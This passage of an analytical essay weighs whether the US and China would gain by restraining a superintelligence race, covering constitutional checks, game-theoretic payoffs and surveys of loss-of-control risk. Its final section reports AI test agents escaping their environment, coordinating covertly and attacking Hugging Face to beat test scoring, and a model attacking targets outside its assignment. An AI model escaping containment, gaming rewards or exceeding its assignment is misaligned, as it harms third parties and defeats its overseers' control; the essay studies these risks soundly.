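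The example also exposes a weakness in premise 4, which treats each state as a single actor that fears for its political order. The president in the example loses nothing if the constitution fails. Legislators, judges, officers and voters do lose, which gives them a reason to restrain the project, but they may not know that it exists. The person best placed to order a race may see the danger as an opportunity.

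### The same problem for the Party

Katzke and Futerman say that a superintelligence would disrupt the internal order of whichever state built it, but they work this out only for the United States. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view of China. It argues that an authoritarian system already favours concentrated power and suffers no domestic harm from it, so the United States can beat China at frontier AI but not at centralisation.

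The essay is right that China has no contested national elections or independent courts for AI to undermine. But China's leader governs through the Chinese Communist Party, whose roughly 100 million members staff the ministries, courts, state companies and police. If AI did that work, the leader would need the Party much less, and anyone else who gained control of the AI could govern without the leader or the Party.

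Mao Zedong stated the Party's oldest rule on this subject in a 1938 speech, saying that the Party commands the gun and must never let the gun command the Party. Each of the three routes would break this rule. An army of AI systems loyal only to the general secretary would take its orders from him instead of the Party. An allegiance hidden in the systems could give command to a programmer, and exclusive access to them could give it to the head of a laboratory or a military unit.

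China's leadership does not take loyalty for granted even now. In October 2025 the Party expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces, for what it called serious breaches of discipline. Xi Jinping had promoted him to that post. If Xi misjudged him, he could also misjudge the engineers of an AI project, whose work he is much less able to follow.

China's published rules address AI's threat to the Party mainly by regulating the content AI produces for the public. The 2023 measures on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system. A chatbot could follow these rules perfectly while another system from the same family of models allowed one official to do without his colleagues.

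As in Washington, the danger isn't the same for everyone. Senior officials and generals have the most to lose from a system that made them unnecessary, so they may favour restraint. Xi, or a successor, might welcome such a system if he was sure it would obey him. Their private views are unknown, so fear for the Party's monopoly on power can't be relied on to restrain a Chinese project. The Bulletin's essay is also wrong to assume that centralisation does a one-party state no harm.

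### Trusting the Constitution

Katzke and Futerman quote Aschenbrenner's hope that Americans can rely on "the wisdom of the Framers" to preserve a plurality of values after they win. They find a similar appeal to the founders in a 2024 report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to outcompete China in technology.

Nuclear weapons offer some support for this confidence. American presidents have had the authority to launch them for some 80 years, and none has used it to stay in office. But nuclear weapons would be of little help in a coup, because a president can't use them to arrest senators or run ministries, and needs military officers to cooperate in launching them. A superintelligence could do the detailed work of governing and policing as well as fighting.

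*Federalist* 51, which Katzke and Futerman quote, relies on ambition to counteract ambition. Andy Hall, a political economist, develops the idea in *The Enlightened Absolutists*, which also appeared on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). He argues that constitutions work by making people who abuse power worse off for doing so. They divide power, as the Roman republic did among its consuls, senate and assemblies. They also have to be self-enforcing, so that each holder of power has the means and the motive to stop the others. If one office has a decisive advantage, the others lack the means to stop it.

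This reply therefore fails under Aschenbrenner's own assumption. The checks can shape a project before it succeeds, but he expects the crucial period to be an intelligence explosion lasting perhaps a year, when a president would be under pressure to set aside anything that slowed the work.

### Sharing control

Another reply is to divide the technology among multiple suppliers. The Bulletin's essay recommends this, arguing that an authoritarian rival can't copy such a system without losing control. Concentrated control also worried OpenAI's founders. Hall recalls a 2017 memo in which Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever warned Elon Musk against a structure that would let him "become a dictator if you chose to."

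If a government has several AI suppliers, some may refuse uses that a sole supplier might accept. In early 2026 Anthropic would not let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk in response. The refusal shows that a private company can check the government, but only weakly, because the government can punish a supplier or turn to another that sets fewer limits.

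A decisive advantage makes it hard to keep power divided. If a lead of several months over China is enough to overpower China, a lead of several months over another American company may be enough to overpower that company and the government too. Separate projects keep one another in check only while they are close in capability, which is also when they are most tempted to cut corners on safety. They also give spies more places to steal from, so a government worried about theft would push for one tightly guarded project.

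Joint command of a single system would avoid some of this. The president, a committee of Congress and a court might each hold a key, with all three needed to retrain the system or use it inside the country. Giving keys to three agencies would achieve much less, because the president can dismiss the people who run them. Joint command could work even if the winner had a decisive advantage, but the keys would have to be in place before the system became powerful, and the system would have to enforce the requirement against its own engineers. A hurried project is unlikely to meet either condition.

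Dispersing AI too widely is also dangerous. In *AGI, governments, and free societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) start from the idea that liberty survives in a narrow corridor between a state too strong for society to restrain and one too weak to govern. They argue that AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction, towards a "despotic Leviathan" with enormous surveillance powers or an "absent Leviathan" that has lost its authority to private groups using AGI.

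### A flawed winner

Some advocates would accept all this and still prefer an American victory. They say the United States might keep its constitution after winning, whereas a victorious Chinese government would have no such restraints to lose. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by the United States would be preferable as long as it stayed liberal and democratic. Amodei wants democracies to lead, but in *The Adolescence of Technology* he lists democratic governments and AI companies among those who might misuse AI to seize power.

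This reply holds up better than the others under the assumption of a decisive advantage. If one of the two countries is certain to win, a 50% chance that American democracy survives is better than handing victory to Beijing. But Aschenbrenner prefers a democratic winner because democracies can correct their mistakes. An American government that no longer answered to its courts and voters would have lost that ability, and its promise not to interfere in other countries would be no more reliable than a dictator's.

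The comparison also changes if both countries agree not to build superintelligence and Washington trusts the agreement. The alternative to an American superintelligence would then be a China without one, and the United States would not have to risk its own constitutional order.

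## When each state gains by holding back if the other does

An agreement not to build superintelligence is worth little if each government would break it once it felt sure that the other was keeping it. Both governments could be in that position even if they preferred a world without superintelligence to a race. Premise 4 therefore has to mean that each state would hold back if it knew the other would, not only that each prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race.

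### The two games

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950. In the usual story, police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. Trust doesn't help, because a suspect who is certain his partner will stay silent still gains by betraying him.

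In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, two parties will cooperate if each trusts the other to do so. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, and either can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while his partner chases rabbits goes hungry. Each prefers the stag if his partner will help, and a rabbit otherwise.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium, or stable outcome, is mutual defection. In the trust dilemma, mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium, and both players prefer it.

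An agreement between states in a prisoner's dilemma needs penalties that outweigh the gains from cheating. In a trust dilemma, each state only needs assurance that the other will comply. Katzke and Futerman suggest that one state could promise to hold back if the other does. Once the other accepted, the first state would have no reason to break its promise in a trust dilemma, though it would in a prisoner's dilemma. They concede that a public statement is a fairly weak commitment, because a government that breaks it loses little more than its credibility.

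### Working out the payoffs

Suppose a state values the possible outcomes as follows. The figures are invented for illustration.

- It builds superintelligence first and keeps control: 10
- Neither state builds it: 6
- Its rival builds it first and keeps control: 2
- Whoever builds it loses control: 0

Let *p* be the chance of losing control when one state races alone, and *r* the chance when both race. Since racers tend to skimp on safety, *r* is probably higher than *p*. Assume also that a state racing alone always finishes first, and that two racers are equally likely to win. The state's expected payoffs are then:

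| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 6 | 2(1 − *p*) |
| State races | 10(1 − *p*) | 6(1 − *r*) |

A state that races alone gets 10 if it keeps control and nothing if it doesn't. A state that abstains while its rival races gets 2 if the rival keeps control. When both race and the winner keeps control, each state is equally likely to get 10 or 2, for an average of 6.

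If its rival holds back, a state does better to hold back than to cheat when 6 > 10(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.4. If its rival races, the state does better to race than to abstain unless *r* exceeds 1 − (1 − *p*)/3. For example, if *p* is 0.5, abstaining is better only if *r* is above 0.83.

These two conditions produce three main regions:

| Region | Example | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
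|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | *p* = 0.2, *r* = 0.3 | Race (8 against 6) | Race (4.2 against 1.6) |
| Trust dilemma | *p* = 0.5, *r* = 0.7 | Hold back (6 against 5) | Race (1.8 against 1) |
| Harmony | *p* = 0.5, *r* = 0.9 | Hold back (6 against 5) | Hold back (1 against 0.6) |

In the harmony region, each state would stop even if the other went ahead, so neither would need an agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma region, both states would be better off with mutual restraint than with a mutual race, but each would cheat on an agreement. The case for an agreement that serves each state's own interest therefore depends on the states being in a trust dilemma.

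In a fourth possibility, *p* is below 0.4 but *r* is above the other threshold. Each state would then want to do the opposite of its rival, as in a game of chicken. This could happen only if a second racer at least doubled the danger.

In the trust dilemma, a state's best choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to hold back. In the example, holding back gains the state 1 point if the rival also holds back (6 instead of 5) and loses it 0.8 points if the rival races (1 instead of 1.8). Holding back is therefore the better choice if the state thinks there is at least a 0.8/1.8, or about 44%, chance that its rival will too. It could reasonably hold back even if it thought the rival slightly more likely to race. A government that put the chance below 44% would need inspections or some other evidence before holding back.

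### Where the thresholds come from

The 0.4 threshold is what a state would gain by winning instead of accepting mutual restraint (10 − 6), divided by the difference between winning and losing control (10 − 0). It follows from the assumed payoffs and is not an empirical estimate. A state that thought loss of control was far worse, at −90, would refuse to cheat on a restrained rival if *p* was above 4%.

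The threshold could also be higher. A government might value mutual restraint at only 3 because it thought the world badly needed the medicines and wealth that superintelligence could bring. It would then cheat unless *p* exceeded 0.7, and would prefer even a mutual race to mutual restraint if *r* was below 0.5. People usually describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, which assumes that both sides want to stop, but some of the people running AI companies may not want to.

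*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, derives a similar threshold. If the outcome in which nobody builds AGI has a value of 0, and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game is a trust dilemma when the chance of doom exceeds 10%.

The post answers Hunter Ash, who argues that AGI is not like nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but people worried about AI think building AGI is the same as firing it. A state that abstained would have no way to retaliate once its rival succeeded. Ash concludes that deterrence would work only if the chance of doom were well above 50%.

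The teacher replies that the line between the two games does not depend on how bad it would be to lose. In the figures above, the 0.4 likewise does not depend on the value of a rival's win. That value does affect how much trust a state needs. If a rival's controlled win were worth 0 instead of 2, making it as bad as loss of control, the state in the example would have to be 60% sure, instead of 44%, that its rival would hold back.

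Ash's argument is therefore a good reason to demand strict inspections. It doesn't show that the United States would gain by racing if it knew that China was holding back.

The teacher also considers the case where the loser's AI can escape control as well as the winner's. Suppose each of two projects independently had a chance *p* of losing control of its AI, and either failure would be a disaster for everyone. With the values above, a state would then do better to hold back even against a racer if *p* were above two thirds, because joining in would add a second chance of disaster.

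### Katzke and Futerman's figures

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with a table in which each player gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, one player gets 2 and the other gets 0. By the usual convention, the first number in each pair is the payoff to the player whose choices label the rows. Read that way, a player who cooperates with a defector gets 2, so cooperating would always be the better choice. The game would then be harmony rather than a trust dilemma, and neither state would need to trust the other.

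The table shows a trust dilemma only if the first number in each cell is the payoff to the player whose choices run along the top. This is evidently what was meant, because according to the text a state should race if its rival does. On this reading, a state gets 2 by racing alone and 0 by holding back while its rival races.

On this reading, a state should hold back if it puts the chance that the other will at more than one in nine, or about 11%. Holding back while the other races loses it only 1 point (0 instead of 1), whereas racing while the other holds back loses it 8 (2 instead of 10). The threshold is so low because racing has almost no value in these figures, even for a state with no competitor. The figures are not based on any estimated chance of war or loss of control.

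Katzke and Futerman call the preference for restraint extreme, and say their analysis would hold even if it were mild. The game would still be a trust dilemma, but the states would need to trust each other much more. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, each state would have to be at least 50% sure that the other would hold back.

In their example, which weighs a 10% risk of losing control against a 20% risk from a Chinese project, the United States should build unless it is at least 90% sure that China will hold back. That threshold is much higher than the one from their table.

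The example is still a trust dilemma because the United States would have no reason to take the 10% risk if it were certain that China would abstain. But one paper contains thresholds of 11% and 90%, so even if a race is a trust dilemma, mutual restraint could be easy or very hard to reach.

### When acceleration pays

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), concludes that the race may or may not be a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, two countries each choose either a baseline pace of development or a faster pace that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one of them builds AGI and receives a payoff *A*, while the other receives a payoff *B*.

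If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer the same harm, *c*, from loss of control, war between great powers and the misuse of AGI to make weapons.

Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than the shared cost *c*, and a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if it is smaller. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and acceleration cuts the cautious country's chance to 25%, the gain is 2, so mutual caution is stable if the shared cost is above 2.

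In this model, a country always does better to accelerate if its rival does. The danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country whose rival has accelerated faces no extra danger by accelerating too. In the terms used earlier, *r* equals *p*, which rules out harmony. Abraham and colleagues recognise that the game would change if a second racer added to the danger.

The RAND model does not test a ban on building AGI. Even if both countries are cautious, one of them still builds it, but without incurring the cost *c*. This fits the view that careful developers could control AGI. Someone who agrees with Aguirre that nobody could control a superintelligence would expect caution only to delay disaster.

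Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each. In the meantime, the countries earn returns from ordinary progress, and either can punish the other for cheating by accelerating permanently. Mutual caution can then be stable even if a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, provided that AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and both countries earn more from steady development than from a mutual race.

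But a threat to punish cheating deters less as AGI gets closer, because fewer rounds remain in which to carry it out. The model leaves this problem out because it assumes AGI is equally likely to arrive in each round. If the chance rises as the technology improves, governments would find cooperation easiest to establish early, when it seems least urgent.

The model also assumes that both countries view the dangers the same way. Suppose instead that one government in the earlier example puts *p* at 0.5 and the other puts it at 0.2. The optimistic government will race whatever its rival does. The worried one, if it knows this, will probably race too, even though it would have held back if its rival had. Mutual restraint therefore requires both governments to be worried and each to know that the other is.

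In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, Root (2026) analyzes a series of game models and finds that cooperation to stop AGI from spreading could become possible once the models include risks that build up over time.

### When one state is ahead

In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's self-interest. In their model, each state chooses to pause or race, and one state can be more capable than the other. The winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it raced and none if it paused.

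Everything then depends on how bad the catastrophe would be compared with how good it would be to win. For two equally capable states in a contest where the winner takes everything, the paper's formulas give these results when the more capable state usually wins:

| Cost of catastrophe, as a multiple of the value of a safe win | Result |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Trust dilemma |
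| Above about 8.9 | Both pause, whatever the other does |

If the advantage of winning is 30% smaller, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. They also fall if luck has more influence on who wins, because cutting corners then improves a state's chances less.

A different problem arises when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both behaved alike. If a catastrophe would be between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, the leader is better off pausing even if the follower races. The follower is better off racing even if the leader pauses, because cutting corners is its only real chance of catching up. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion. Assurances from the leader would not solve it, because the follower's best choice is to race even when it fully trusts the leader.

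If both states pause in this model, one of them still wins, but safely, so two equally capable states each value a mutual pause at half a win. A lasting ban is different, because a government considering a ban for decades would have to decide how much it values a world without superintelligence, and the thresholds would change with that value.

### The suicide region

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) formally models the "suicide region" that the Lowy Institute's writer described. He argues that the size of the catastrophe does not affect a state's decision to race.

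In his model, the first state to deploy AGI pays a development cost. If the AGI works as intended, that state receives the whole prize. If it doesn't, both states suffer the same catastrophe. Suppose the development cost is 1, the prize is worth 12, each state loses 20 in a catastrophe, and the AGI has an even chance of working. A state that deploys expects 6 − 10 − 1, or −5. If it waits and its rival deploys, it expects −10. It therefore deploys, although it expects to be worse off than if AGI did not exist.

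If the catastrophe costs 200 instead of 20, the state expects −95 from deploying and −100 from waiting. Deploying is still better by 5, because the catastrophe lowers both payoffs equally. With these odds and costs, states will race for any prize worth more than 2. But if the catastrophe costs 20, the prize would have to be worth more than 22 before AGI was worth deploying for its own sake. Tan calls the range between 2 and 22 the suicide region, and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

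The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the rival will deploy if this state doesn't. If neither deployed, each state would get 0, which is better than −5. A state in the suicide region would therefore hold back if it were sure that its rival would too, which makes the region a trust dilemma once mutual restraint is an option.

Tan acknowledges that Abraham and colleagues disagree with him, and explains that they model the choice before a race begins. His own model starts with a race under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. Both models can be right about the stage they describe. If Rendall and colleagues are right that China shows little sign of racing to superintelligence, the two governments are not yet in the race Tan models, though they could start one by assuming that it has begun.

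The value of the catastrophe also cancels out of the comparison only if racing does not make the catastrophe more likely. In the earlier example, where *p* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.7, racing was the better response to a rival that raced. If loss of control were worth −5 instead of 0, the state would expect −1.7 from racing and −1.5 from abstaining, so it would abstain. Since racing tends to reduce safety, how bad the catastrophe is probably matters.

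Tan identifies a further danger when each side believes it is the more careful one, since they can't both be right. Suppose a state thinks that its own AGI has a 60% chance of working and its rival's only 50%. If a catastrophe would lose it 20 points, going first reduces its expected loss by 2 points, which is more than the development cost of 1. It would deploy an AGI that was worth nothing to it just to stop its rival from deploying one. The worse it thinks the catastrophe would be, the more it wants to go first. According to Tan, Amodei, Altman and Musk have all justified taking part in the race by saying they would be more careful than others.

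He therefore expects a "warning shot", a serious but survivable accident, to do little to slow a race. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic after the accidents of 2026 are weak evidence against this prediction, because companies have less to fear from each other than the US and China do.

Tan's main remedies are to require anyone who deploys an AGI to post collateral, which they would forfeit if it were unsafe, and to share the winnings. He admits that no government or company could post enough collateral to cover a global catastrophe. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 48% of the prize for both states to wait as long as is best for them jointly. A winner with a decisive military advantage could refuse to share it.

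### "Better dead than red"

The models assume that governments fear losing control at least as much as they fear losing to a rival. Some Americans in the Cold War used the slogan "better dead than red", meaning they would rather die than live under communism. The Lowy Institute's writer attributes a similar preference to states today. *Please don't win the AI race* includes an invented scene in which members of Congress agree to threaten China with a nuclear strike because they would rather risk nuclear war than submit to totalitarian AI.

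Katzke and Futerman rule this preference out by assuming that states put survival first. They cite Nathan Sears, who argues that a threat to humanity is a threat to every nation, since no nation can outlive humanity. A state that cares only about survival can therefore consider defeat as bad as extinction but not worse, though real leaders may not reason this way.

Even if a government is extremely afraid of defeat, mutual restraint is possible, but much more fragile. Suppose the government valued a rival's controlled win at −10 and loss of control at 0. With *p* at 0.5 and *r* at 0.7, it would still face a trust dilemma, because it would get 6 from mutual restraint and only 5 from racing alone. But it would have to be 83% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself.

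The argument is weaker still if a government values victory extremely highly. If it valued its own controlled win at 100, it would race even if its rival held back, unless the chance of losing control was above 94%. Below that threshold, no assurance from the rival would persuade it to hold back, and an agreement would need penalties that few states could impose.

A leader might value victory this highly even if most citizens did not. A reader commenting on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that superintelligence might offer an ageing ruler the chance to live more or less for ever instead of dying within a few decades. The commenter doubts that people in government think about this yet, but says that the heads of AI companies very well might. An ambitious president might also want the power that a superintelligence would give him at home. Roussel and colleagues add that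 elections every four years can lead a party to put winning ahead of the country's long-term interests.

Leaders have gambled with their citizens' lives. Kennedy and Khrushchev both risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, but both also made concessions to end the crisis, which suggests that they did not prefer destruction to a partial defeat. Losing control of an AGI would also threaten leaders more personally than most wars do. A ruler who cares nothing for his citizens can hope to survive a war in a bunker, but he would lose his own power if he lost control of the AGI. He would therefore have to be reckless with his own position to race.

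## How likely loss of control is judged to be

Two advisers could agree about China, the value of superintelligence and the harm of losing control of it, and still give opposite advice because they disagree about how likely loss of control is. Better intelligence about China would not settle that disagreement. In the earlier example, a controlled win was worth 10, mutual restraint 6 and loss of control 0. An adviser who puts the chance of losing control at 2% will value racing against a restrained China at 9.8 and recommend it over mutual restraint. One who puts the chance at 50% will value racing at 5 and recommend holding back.

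Published estimates range from less than 0.01% to almost 100%. Some of this spread is real disagreement about AI, but some of it comes from people estimating different events.

### What people are estimating

A state permanently loses control of an AI system only if three things happen. The system has to be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. It then has to escape their power to correct it or shut it down, and they have to be unable ever to regain control. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system has a 50% chance of being misaligned, that a misaligned system has a 40% chance of escaping control, and that people then have a 50% chance of never recovering it. The chance of permanent loss is 10%. Someone who agrees about misalignment and recovery, but thinks engineers would stop nine out of ten misaligned systems from escaping, would put it at 2.5%.

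AI researchers seem to consider misalignment much more likely than permanent loss of control. Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023 for AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Forty percent of researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, according to Rendall and colleagues, but the median estimate of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%. The gap is smaller among ordinary Americans. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults in October 2025, 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control, and 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity.

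The argument also covers outcomes short of extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes extinction from irreversible disempowerment, which could develop gradually without an acute catastrophe. A country whose people survived but were dependent on an AI would have lost its independence as completely as a conquered one. Estimates of extinction alone therefore understate the danger in premise 2. Estimates of catastrophe from AI in general may overstate it, since they can include terrorists using AI to make a virus.

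Most surveys ask about the overall risk of disaster, but a government deciding whether to race needs to know the risk if it races. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of disaster from superintelligence, but only a 50% chance that anyone will build it, must put the risk at 20% if someone does. As a reader commenting on Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, optimistic forecasts may also assume that governments will step in. A government can't use such a forecast as a reason not to step in.

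### The surveys

Grace and her colleagues asked for the probability that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reports that the 1,321 answers from 2023 had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% ranging from 0 to 70%. Grace and her colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance. Among respondents who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

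AI Impacts published its latest survey round in September 2026, but asked the questions in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading AI venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. The median answer to the question about extinction or disempowerment was now 10% and the mean 18.3%.

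The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, and 10% is the next common answer after 5%, so the doubling may reflect only a small shift in opinion.

The 10% response rate could have biased the results considerably, since worried researchers may be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about AI's future. AI Impacts also thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it drew on. All the responses were given well before the accidents of 2026.

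Respondents with similar fears also disagreed about how fast AI should develop. Asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Portfolio reports that in a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, though someone can think a disaster has a 5% chance and still worry more about deepfakes.

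A newer but much smaller survey supports the same conclusion. Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in the first days of October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. But 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

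The Forecasting Research Institute, which tracks how accurate forecasters turn out to be, comes closer to the figure a government needs, because it asks people to imagine particular futures. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked its expert panel for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity died within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these median answers:

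| Date by which the catastrophe happens | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow case, AI is only a capable assistant. In the rapid case, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work, which is roughly what racers hope for. Experts thus put the risk about five times higher in the world a successful race would produce than in the slow case. But the figures exclude losses of control that kill no one, and they include catastrophes that people cause with AI. Some panellists gave low figures because they expected smaller accidents to frighten governments into acting first.

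A 10% figure can also refer to something far milder. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts convened by the MIT AI Risk Initiative saw a 10% chance that AI would kill over a million people or cost over $100 billion in the next five years, unless developers and governments added safeguards. A cyberattack that expensive would count. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that only 9 of the panel's 272 members worked at frontier AI companies and that 125 listed AI pursuing its own goals among their fields of expertise.

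Asking AI systems about the risk doesn't help much. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10.0%. Many of the models had probably been trained on the surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to polls, experts, researchers or forecasters. The models' answers vary far less than researchers' answers do, so someone who asks a chatbot may wrongly conclude that there is a consensus.

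### People who name a figure

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, then wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

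Others give higher estimates. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives at least 10%, which he calls "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, says about 50%, without a time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if governments don't regulate AI and developers don't coordinate a slowdown (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). Because of that condition, his figure is the closest of these to an estimate of the risk in an unrestrained race.

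Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include war and tyranny as well as loss of control. Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but the statement did not include a probability.

These people are not a representative sample of their profession. Nanda and Irving appear in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which admits that it found people through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented (SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*). Cynics suspect companies of exaggerating the danger to attract regulation that would shut out newcomers. Tegmark replies in *The Hopium Wars* that academics have no such motive, and neither do employees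 who risked their shares to speak out. His argument is a good defence of their sincerity, but people who chose to work on AI safety may sincerely overestimate the risk.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are close to certain that humans would lose control of superhuman AI built with present methods. They mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally. They argue that developers train such systems instead of designing them, and so can't inspect or fix the systems' goals. Tegmark has urged companies to calculate the probability that a race to AGI ends in loss of control, which he calls the "Compton constant", and puts his own estimate above 90%.

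Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who long led AI research at Meta, is at the other extreme. He has said AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity, because engineers will make it safe by refining it gradually, as they did with jet engines. Other optimists point out that people dealt with the Y2K bug before it did much harm, or that an AI would need human help to do anything in the physical world.

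Gradual refinement works when engineers survive their mistakes and can study them, as aircraft designers did after many crashes. LeCun's argument therefore depends on early failures being recoverable, but Yudkowsky and Soares deny that a superintelligence would allow a second attempt. Both sides could agree that the first system would probably be misaligned and still disagree about what would follow.

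### The accidents of 2026

In February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) summed up the evidence, with contributions from over 100 other experts and advisers nominated by 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union. It describes how people might lose control of AI systems that could evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down. Experts' views of how likely this is "vary widely" (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*). AI systems at the time lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas (AI Governance Tracker, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

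Five months later, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report and news coverage in August, the attack took place on 11–13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

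*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, learned in six days at OpenAI. They found that the agents had coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored and then to beat it.

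Developers train agents by rewarding measurable success, which is only a stand-in for what they want, and capable agents often find unintended ways to earn the reward. The agents did not need to want power or dislike anyone to carry out the attack. It is therefore good evidence that current training produces systems that break rules to reach a goal, and that hundreds of them can cooperate in doing so without their developer noticing. It is much weaker evidence that a future system would try to take control of a country, and it is not an example of permanent loss of control, because OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it knew.

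The causes of the Hugging Face incident remain unclear. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a proper inquiry would require researchers to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and search the training data for similar behaviour. If such behaviour were common in training, the fault would probably lie in the training method, and other developers would have the same problem. If a few unusual test conditions caused it, better security might be enough. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that security alone will be enough. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one people would get.

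Rendall and colleagues cite the METR and OpenAI reports, and an incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. AISI has also tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with the company's safeguards against hacking switched off. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier and less capable GPT-5.6 Sol, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). Two models are too few to establish a trend, and nobody was harmed.

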